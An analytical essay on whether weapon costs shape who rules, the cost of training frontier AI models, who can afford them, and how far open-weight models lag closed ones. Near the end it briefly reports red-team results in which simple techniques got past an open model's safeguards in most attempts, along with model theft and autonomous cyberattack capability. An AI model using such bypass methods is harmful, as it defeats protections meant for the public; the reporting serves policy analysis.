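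A ruler who expects a revolt may buy more weapons, in which case the weapons would be a symptom of trouble. Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, therefore predicted each country's arsenal from what other countries had adopted, giving more weight to nearby ones, and used only that predicted part. Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, reran the analysis for 169 countries. The main results held when they left out one country, decade or region at a time, and when they gave old weapons less weight. They were less confident in the checks meant to show that the geographic prediction is unrelated to income, trade and war. Those links looked statistically significant under a different test, though they lacked the computing power to run more than a simplified version of it.

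So the quality of a government's weapons probably affects its chances of surviving a revolt, but the effect of price is less clear. Hariri and Wingender note that a tank or an aircraft costs far more than a musket but causes more destruction per dollar and per soldier. On their account, autocrats benefited because force had become cheaper, which is nearly the opposite of Orwell's reason. The data can't settle the point because they record whether a government has a weapon, but not what it paid or what its opponents have. The assault rifle counts as an advance for the state, even though it is cheap and many insurgents use it.

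### Weapons that broke the rule

By the fourteenth century, infantry with cheap weapons were defeating expensively equipped knights. Flemish townsmen on foot beat French cavalry at Courtrai in 1302, English archers did the same at Crécy in 1346 and Agincourt in 1415, and Swiss pikemen destroyed the Duke of Burgundy's army in 1476 and 1477. At Pavia in 1525, soldiers with handguns cut down the French king's heavy cavalry. Some Swiss cantons were governed by open assemblies of their men, as the theory would predict. But England narrowed its electorate in 1430, fifteen years after Agincourt, when a new law limited voting in county elections to men with freehold land worth 40 shillings a year.

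Rulers could also reject a weapon that might empower their subjects. Allen and Leeson (2015), in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption*, try to explain why France and Scotland kept the inferior crossbow for more than a century while losing to English archers. The longbow was cheap and easy to make, but a ruler who relied on it had to train large numbers of subjects, and a rebellious noble could then recruit them. Allen and Leeson argue that only England was stable enough to take the risk. Leeson and Piano (2021), in *The golden age of mercenaries*, describe how Italian city-states instead replaced their citizen armies with foreign soldiers between the mid-thirteenth and mid-fifteenth centuries, as infantry was becoming more important.

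Quigley's training requirement would exclude longbows and pikes. This is a reasonable defense of his version of the theory, though it weakens Orwell's. But if a scholar can reclassify a weapon after seeing which kind of government followed, the theory rules out very little.

The atom bomb was as expensive as Orwell had concluded, and great powers have avoided using it on one another, much as he predicted. But he was wrong that it would also make rulers safe from their own subjects. The United States, Britain, France and India all built the bomb and still hold competitive elections. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 with tens of thousands of warheads. South Africa's white minority government built six bombs, dismantled them, and lost power in the election of 1994. A ruler can't use a nuclear weapon on a crowd in his own capital. For similar reasons, Hariri and Wingender (2025), in *A new data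 set on arms technology adoption 1816-2023*, left out ballistic missiles, which governments rarely use at home. Tanks fit the theory better. Soviet commanders used them to crush the Hungarian uprising in 1956, and the Chinese government used them to crush the Beijing protests in 1989.

The Kalashnikov has helped insurgents take power more than it has helped bring about democracy. Movements armed with it won in Vietnam, Angola, Mozambique and Afghanistan, and none of them set up a competitive democracy when they won. Mozambique's liberation movement, for example, ran a one-party state until 1990. A cheap weapon can help a disciplined group overthrow a government, but the group then controls the weapons, the army and the ministries. Orwell claimed only that cheap weapons give ordinary people a chance, and the rifle did give some of them one. Yet the crowds that brought down the communist governments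 of East Germany and Czechoslovakia in 1989 carried hardly any weapons. They succeeded because the authorities did not order their forces to shoot, or could not count on them to do it.

### How far to trust it in a forecast

The historical evidence contains fewer independent cases than the statistics suggest. The study of great powers counts France and Germany in 1917 as two country-years, but they were fighting the same war. Cavalry was one invention that spread among the 35 regions in Seshat, so they are not 35 independent tests of its effects. Quigley's history of the West has only five changes from one kind of weapon to the other. With so few independent cases, the theory's predictions about the effect of something new should have wide margins of error.

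Causation also runs both ways. French kings' fear of rebellion affected their choice of bow. Onorato and colleagues found that, other things being equal, democracies put about 1.3 percent more of their population under arms in wartime than other great powers did. Voters may be more willing to serve, so votes and large armies may go together partly because votes make large armies possible.

The hardest problem for a forecaster is that historians choose the important weapons after seeing what happened. Hariri and Wingender included an improvement to an existing weapon only if it had proved superior in widespread use. That rule makes sense for studying the past, but nobody can apply it to a new weapon. In the 1880s, a list of decisive weapons might well have included the torpedo boat, which some naval writers expected to make battleships useless. People now trying to name the decisive use of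 AI are in the same position as those writers.

History is also a poor guide to timing. Empires came centuries after cavalry, and universal conscription came decades after the railway, whereas the leading AI model can change several times in a year. Political institutions may not respond any faster than they used to, in which case observers could misjudge AI's later effects from its early ones.

The price of a technology should therefore count for little in a forecast of who will rule. The record better supports the claims that governments grant some rights to people whose dangerous service they need and that governments with better means of repression are harder to overthrow. For AI, then, it is more useful to ask how many soldiers, police officers and clerks a government could do without than what a model cost to train. Even that question goes beyond the evidence, because every weapon in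 these studies needed operators who could refuse.

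## What does it cost to build a frontier model, and who can pay?

The price of a technology determines who can build it, though it may be a poor guide to who ends up in power. Published cost figures for frontier models range from under $6 million to about $800 billion, mainly because they count different things. The lowest covers one successful training run, priced at an assumed rental rate for the chips. The highest is what one company has promised to spend over several years on compute, much of which will serve its customers.

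### What the famous figures covered

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek noted that this covered only the official training run and excluded all earlier research and experiments. Much of the press coverage omitted that caveat, and many people took the figure for the whole cost of developing the model.

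*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimates for American models. It puts the cost of training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at $40 million. The paper estimates the price of the chips, servers and networking, then counts only the value they lost during the training run. It assumes that hardware loses about 28 percent of its value in a year, so a run that occupies a cluster for 90 days is charged about 8 percent of the cluster's initial value. Buying GPT-4's hardware outright would have cost about $800 million. The 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, which used cloud rental prices, put the same run at about $78 million.

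All three figures for GPT-4 can be right. A company that already owns the chips and has other work for them bears a cost of about $40 million, while a company that rents them pays closer to $78 million. A newcomer that has to buy them needs $800 million before it can start training.

Cottier and colleagues also found that, among 41 models that ranked in the top ten for compute when they came out, the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the most expensive publicly announced run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024, and up to $10 billion within the next two years.

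They also estimated the full cost of developing four models. Pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of it, computing hardware 47 to 64 percent, and energy no more than 6 percent. They assumed that developing a model, including failed attempts, took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute used in the final run.

### The research before the run

That multiplier now looks low. Before a final run, a company tests ideas at small scale, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They used earlier estimates for OpenAI and, for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the documents both companies published when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The last column is each company's research budget multiplied by the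 share they found.

| Company and period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Each row covers all the models that a company released over about a year, so the shares aren't directly comparable with a multiplier for one model. They are also rough, since a single video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run spending, and without it the company's share drops to about 12 percent. If DeepSeek's share fell between MiniMax's and OpenAI's, though, its $5.6 million run would have rested on a research program whose compute cost roughly $25 million to $58 million, before salaries.

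Denain and Wu asked whether followers can skip exploratory work. A company that learns which ideas work from papers, rumors or a rival's outputs should be able to put more of its compute into final training runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Developers also pay for staff and for running models for customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. That included $4.1 billion for research compute, $2.7 billion for running models for customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. MiniMax spent $314 million in total in the first nine months of that year, and Z.ai spent $312 million in the first six.

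The leading companies' spending has since grown enormously. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That is more than the company's total expenses for 2025, and far more than the $433 million it spent on compute in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple OpenAI's 2025 budget. A growing share of this money pays for answering customers' queries, so these totals overstate the cost of creating a model.

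A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Spread over the life of the equipment, that works out to about $8.5 billion a year in its model. The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, were on course to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, Axios reported in *AI's compute wars* (2026), though some of that pays for leases, power contracts and upkeep.

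An AI developer can rent computing capacity, but it may have to commit to years of payments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, reports that the company had raised $141 billion, still held $131 billion of it, and had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of compute.

### The price of 10²⁶ operations

Final training runs may not have grown along with those budgets, though most outsiders assumed they had. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He said public estimates had typically been too high. He attributed most of the recent growth in model capabilities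 to better algorithms, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Denain and Wu give the formula for turning a count of operations into money:

cost = operations ÷ (chip speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the chip's peak number of operations per second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilization is the fraction of that peak the chip achieves in practice. The chip falls short of its peak because it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. For the H800, they use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. They assume a utilization of 15 to 35 percent in the main stage of training and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

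At the midpoints of those ranges, 25 percent and $2.25, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 112 million chip-hours, or 47,000 chips running for 100 days, and costs about $250 million. The cost ranges from $120 million under the most favorable assumptions to $560 million under the least favorable.

The cost also depends on how the operations are divided between the stages of training. After the main stage, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Chip utilization is lower in this stage, perhaps 5 to 20 percent. If half of the 10²⁶ operations went to reinforcement learning at 10 percent utilization, the total cost would rise to about $440 million. But newer chips do more work per dollar than the H800, so a company with the latest hardware should pay less than these estimates.

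So most of the year's Claude models probably cost no more than a few hundred million dollars each to train, and many considerably less. That is well under the billion-dollar trend of 2024 and a small fraction of the ten billion that Amodei had thought possible. The trend may still hold for the very largest models. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the top of Anthropic's range, the Mythos and Fable models, to have used more computation. One of the cases he considered was 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Fable 5.0, which would cost about $760 million at the midpoint prices.

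Kaplan's disclosure matters to governments because several of their rules for AI developers start at 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that such a threshold can miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ instead, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A run of that size costs about $25 million at the midpoint prices. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent about that much on final runs in a year, so the lower threshold would cover much smaller companies than legislators had in mind.

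### The same ability for less money

A model that costs $250 million to train today will cost far less to match later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method to put many tests on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Using this method, it estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year as methods improve.

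Other estimates vary widely. An earlier study, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and counted only the main stage of training, found a threefold gain a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) included the later stages of training and found a 16-fold to 60-fold gain a year for models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI concludes that the fall is several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more. The table applies four of these rates to a run that costs $250 million today.

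| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $83 million | $28 million |
| 6-fold | $42 million | $7 million |
| 16-fold | $16 million | $1 million |
| 60-fold | $4 million | $70,000 |

The number of operations chips perform per dollar also grows about 1.3-fold each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Combined with a sixfold yearly gain from better methods, this would cut the cost of the run to about $32 million after one year and $4 million after two.

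The top of the range is doubtful because the first company to reach some level of ability may have wasted compute. The next one to reach it would then look unusually efficient, and a trend line through each year's most efficient models would pick up those cases. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 provide a rough check on the sixfold figure. GPT-4 cost about $78 million at rental prices in 2023, and DeepSeek-V3, which did better on most common tests, cost $5.6 million 21 months later. That is a 14-fold fall, or about 4.5-fold a year, from better chips and better methods together. Because V3 was the stronger model, the cost of equal ability must have fallen somewhat faster. A fall of about sixfold a year looks reasonable for planning, while 60-fold looks too high.

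These rates cover only the compute used in the training run. A follower also has to find researchers, collect data and make its own mistakes. If it spent on research in the same proportion as MiniMax, the $42 million run would need about $190 million of compute in total, and the $7 million run about $31 million. Both totals are still far below what the pioneer spent.

### Why the leaders gain too

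Cottier and colleagues inferred from rising costs that only the best-funded organizations would be able to finance frontier models. Others infer from the falling cost of each ability that everyone else will soon be able to compete again. Both can be true, because the first conclusion is about reaching the frontier at any given time and the second is about reaching a fixed level of ability that the frontier has already passed.

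Suppose a leader spends $250 million on a training run every year, a follower spends $42 million, and the cost of training a given model falls to one-sixth over a year. The follower can then train last year's leading model, while the leader can train one that would have cost $1.5 billion a year earlier. The follower has gained a new ability but still has one-sixth of the leader's effective compute. This example applies current prices to the access and performance effects that Pilz and colleagues describe. Until models reach the performance ceiling in their account, the follower closes the gap only if the leader stops spending.

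The example assumes that everyone gets the new methods at the same time, which flatters the follower. Leading companies find many of the improvements themselves and can keep them private for a while. Finding them takes compute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

progress in methods ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

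Researchers devise and code experiments, and compute runs them, so neither is much use without the other. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about 35 times MiniMax's. Under the formula, OpenAI would improve its methods about five times as fast as MiniMax if the two had equally many and equally good researchers.

Under this formula, having more compute becomes a bigger advantage if AI can do the researchers' work. Compute then supplies labor as well as experiments, and since the two exponents add up to one, 35 times the compute would bring 35 times the progress. This is an extrapolation, and real research would run into other limits first. Still, it gives reason to doubt that better algorithms will make compute unimportant. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as AI takes on more algorithm research, even if training runs don't get much larger.

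The formula also describes discovery rather than imitation. A follower that reads the published papers, or trains its model on the leader's outputs, gets much of the benefit without running the experiments itself. How soon followers can do this is a separate question from how much it costs them.

Leading developers can also use efficiency gains to sell more. When a model costs less to train and run, its owner can lower prices or widen its margins, then spend the extra revenue on more compute. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) call this the compute feedback loop in *An update on AI's most important number*. By August 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than $40 billion, and Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion. Axios reported in April that the cost of compute was plummeting while total spending kept rising, because use was growing faster than prices were falling. Economists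 call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after the Victorian economist who saw more efficient steam engines increase Britain's use of coal.

### Who can pay

Three prices are useful for comparing budgets. A single training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $250 million. A follower's laboratory, including staff and experiments, costs about $500 million a year, which is between the yearly spending rates of MiniMax and Z.ai in 2025. Compute and infrastructure for a leading company cost $40 billion a year, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026. The military budgets below are the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's figures for 2024. The Taliban's income is the highest estimate that United Nations monitors gave in 2021, shortly before the movement took Kabul.

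| Who, and with what money | One run ($250 million) | Follower's laboratory ($500 million a year) | Leader's compute ($40 billion a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: $997 billion military budget | 0.03% | 0.05% | 4% |
| Poland: $38 billion military budget | 0.7% | 1.3% | 105% |
| Anthropic: $131 billion in hand, October 2026 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31% |
| Taliban: $1.6 billion yearly income | 16% | 31% | 25 times its income |

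A large state could pay any of these prices. Four percent of the American military budget is a lot of money, but the United States has sustained weapons programs on that scale before. It has no particular reason to fund frontier models while private companies are doing so.

A middle power such as Poland could afford to train models that match what the leaders had a year or two earlier. In 2020 Poland agreed to pay $4.6 billion for 32 F-35 fighters, and a follower's laboratory would cost about a ninth of that each year. Keeping level with the leaders would take more than its whole military budget. Electricity is another limit. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts of demand would take up about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. Countries of that size can still host a few gigawatt-scale sites,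 and a run of 10²⁶ operations needs only a small part of one. The 47,000 chips in the calculation above would draw about 60 megawatts, not counting cooling. Whether a government can get the chips depends on export controls as well as money.

Small runs are also easier to hide. Some proposals for international agreements on AI rely on inspectors watching every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. backslashN thought Kaplan's figures weakened such plans, because a cheating state would need fewer chips than the planners had assumed. Nesov was less worried, because the most dangerous abilities may still take more than 10²⁶ operations. As training becomes more efficient each year, inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters.

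The richest companies can afford to build frontier models, but some are financially stretched. Epoch AI expected the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, which would mean drawing on savings or borrowing. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, studied Anthropic's expansion and thought that finance was unlikely to be the first constraint on compute. That judgment depends on lenders remaining confident in the revenue.

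Frontier AI differs most from guns and fortresses in who pays for it. The rulers Bean and Tilly describe had to tax their subjects to pay for war, but the money for frontier AI comes mostly from customers, shareholders and lenders. An expensive technology therefore doesn't automatically strengthen the state. A government can tax AI companies, regulate them or buy from them, but it has to bargain with them for what they build. If investors stopped funding these companies, only a few large states could afford to continue at the same scale, and those states' bargaining position would quickly improve.

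Armed groups are not in a position to build a frontier model. Even the Taliban at its richest would have had to spend nearly a third of its income to run a laboratory that trails the frontier. It would also have needed to recruit specialists whom companies pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, buy chips despite sanctions, and protect a 60-megawatt building from air strikes. Falling costs would not remove those obstacles. Such a movement could easily afford the $7 million that a training run might cost in two years, but it would still have to find people who know how to do it. It could more realistically get a capable model by using one that somebody else has already paid for.

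## How quickly do others get what the leaders have?

A movement that can't build a frontier model can rent one on the day it comes out, provided the developer will sell to it. But the developer can watch how the movement uses the model and close its account. To get the same ability without that control, the movement has to wait until a more widely available model reaches the same level. The time between the leading model reaching that level and the more widely available one doing so is called the capability lag. At the start of December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one on a general index. Estimates for particular skills, such as hacking, ran to six or seven months.

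### Routes out of the laboratory

Publishing a model's weights is the fastest way for others to get what the leaders have, because it gives them a finished model, though not the means of making the next one. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Users can run and adapt such a model, but they can't rebuild it, and they depend on its developer for a better one.

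Much of the rest used to spread through published methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. They expected new methods to spread mainly through leaks, staff who change employers, and rivals who have the same idea independently. Developers have not become more open since. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

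Distillation gets around some of this secrecy. The follower sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The answers are valuable because the leader has already paid for the experiments that made them good. But a follower needs a fairly capable model to start from, and it can't learn from a system the leader keeps private. Leaders can also cut off accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, or show users a model's conclusions and hide its intermediate reasoning.

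Someone who steals a model could have it as soon as its developer does, without waiting for a release. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, states and major terrorist groups among those who may try to break into a developer's systems and copy its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would have only that version, though, and would still need the chips to run it.

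### How the lag is measured

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight release, it counts the days between when a publicly available closed model first scored as high and when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score.

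No better open-weight model appeared in the following weeks, so the lag had grown to 93 days by December 3. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on that date, although Amazon had released it only two days earlier. The lag on release day is therefore the shortest that users will see until the next release.

To average over this cycle, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright,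 the average lag was six months.

The choice matters because the scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). But the plausible range for K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, and its top exceeds the 158.2 scored by GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later.

Lags in hacking tend to be longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the 20-hour network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI regards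 the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models trailed by six to ten months.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that by October 2026 the best open-weight model at hacking was Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, which matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI and Barry used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap widened between summer and autumn. The lag is also longer for at least one other skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models about seven months behind on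 a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

Tests with public questions probably understate how far open-weight models lag behind the leaders. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 tests and estimates a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively for the public tests.

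Estimates can disagree even about a single model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an online chart based on a different Artificial Analysis index, matches DeepSeek-V3 of December 2024 with a closed model from 9.8 months earlier, the widest gap on the chart. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored V3 at 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 95.5, with the best result of each period set to 100. It counted the two as equals, which would make the lag about seven months. DeepSeek's R1, released a few weeks after V3, was only 130 days behind on Raschka's scale.

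A single release can sharply cut the lag behind the leaders, so the trend is a poor basis for forecasts. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* charts the lag and predicts that it will disappear on the date in the title. On December 3, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

### What a few months are worth

METR measures ability by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, timed by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that on METR's largely software tasks this length now doubles about every 3.6 months. If a follower is L months behind on the same trend, the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

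2^(L/3.6)

The leading public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A model three months behind would reach about 15 hours, and one six and a half months behind would reach about 8. The table converts the main estimates the same way.

| Estimate | Lag | Leader's tasks are longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model, December 2026 | 93 days | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | 2.2 |
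| Raschka, best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days | 3.1 |
| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 3.2 to 3.8 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months | 4.7 to 6.9 |

The conversion is rough, because a general index and a set of hacking tests don't measure the same thing as METR's tasks. Mozilla made a more direct estimate, which it calls simplified, by fitting curves to METR's earlier data. It found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that the length of tasks models can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Mozilla's figure that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long uses the closed models' doubling time, since 2^(4.4/5.5) is 1.74.

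If both of Mozilla's rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. The newer METR figure makes that unlikely, because the leading models' horizon now doubles faster than Mozilla estimated for either group. At 3.6 months per doubling, a lag of 4.4 months means the leading models' horizon is 2.3 times as long as the open models'.

The leaders' advantage can also grow while the lag stays the same. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 131 days, or 4.3 months. At that rate, a three-month lag meant a 1.6-fold gap, compared with 1.8-fold now.

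The true lag is probably longer than the public one. Raschka and Epoch AI both caution that companies may have stronger models than they have released. If Anthropic had a private model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before the public did, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been five months behind on December 3, and the factor would be 2.6.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to trusted defenders, so a comparison of public models would leave it out. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. By late September, Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in warning about it, but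 the claim also implies that Anthropic's own lead was short, about five months.

The hidden part of the lag matters most to someone who faces the developer itself or a government with early access to its models. A small country's police force probably buys the same publicly available models as everyone else. For a dissident there, the public lag is a better measure of the police's advantage, though it may overstate that advantage if the police are slow to adopt new tools.

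### Catching up and falling behind

The access effect, the falling cost of a given level of performance, can be very large. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect benefits everyone who trains a model, even small spenders, so it doesn't by itself put the leaders further ahead. Leaders pull away because they also invest more over time and keep some of the better methods to themselves. They may also find new methods faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's assessment of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. A company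 that has the best models first can use them to develop the next ones, while its followers do their research with weaker assistants.

People who use published weights can therefore gain a great deal in absolute terms and still remain behind.

Absolute ability is what counts when a task has a fixed standard and nobody is working against the user. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an application that recognizes a short list of spoken commands, which wouldn't benefit from a model that understands rarer words. Similarly, a ministry that wants its laws in five languages has to wait until an open-weight model translates well enough, but after that it loses nothing by lagging behind the leaders. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the cost of a task falls steeply once a freely licensed model can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

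Relative ability matters when an opponent adapts. If two intelligence services search the same software for flaws, the slower one may find only flaws that the other has already used or repaired. Waiting three months doesn't help the slower service, because the faster one will also have advanced by then.

In some contests that fall between these cases, the leader can use the lag to prepare. AISI describes the gap in hacking as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The defenders who received Mythos Preview used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But each flaw still has to be fixed everywhere the software is used. If a hospital takes a year to install a repair and attackers catch up after five months, the hospital is exposed for the other seven. A rich state with slow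 institutions may therefore benefit less from a long lead than a nimbler state does from a short one.

### Who keeps publishing?

A lag of three months depends on developers continuing to publish their models' weights, and most of the leading developers that do this are Chinese. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, had open weights. Chinese developers built seven of those eight.

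If they all stopped, nobody could recall the models they had already released. But after a year without a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be 15 months behind instead of three, which at the current rate is a factor of about 18. American releases would limit the damage. If those releases stayed as far behind as Ergo was in December, users of open weights would face a lag of about six months.

Some developers that have published model weights have withheld them for other models. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, but Epoch AI lists its Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through the company's own interface. Alibaba also offers Qwen3-Max only through its own interface, though it publishes the weights of smaller Qwen models. Amazon moved toward openness in December, when it released the weights of Ergo.

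Moonshot's reasons for publishing may not last either. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights could let other organizations run K3 on their own chips, spreading the model further than Moonshot could by itself. A company with plenty of chips would have less to gain from publishing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability.

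Chinese developers may also depend on American models. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In July talks, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

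The two sides also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, the lag would grow if American companies got better at shutting out customers who distill their models. It would change less if Chinese laboratories mostly rely on their own research. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, because they can seldom work out from a model's answers where its training data came from.

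Some Americans want to restrict open weights. Their strongest argument is that nobody can enforce safeguards on a downloaded model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts. The same techniques all failed against the safeguarded Claude models. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has a different objection, warning that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI and Anthropic both make their money mainly from closed models.

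AISI shares the concern about safeguards but also sees benefits. Users of open-weight models can keep their data on their own machines, and no provider can alter or withdraw a model they rely on. Some safety research requires access to the weights. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, gives the example of a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built its own speech models for a language with no commercial market.

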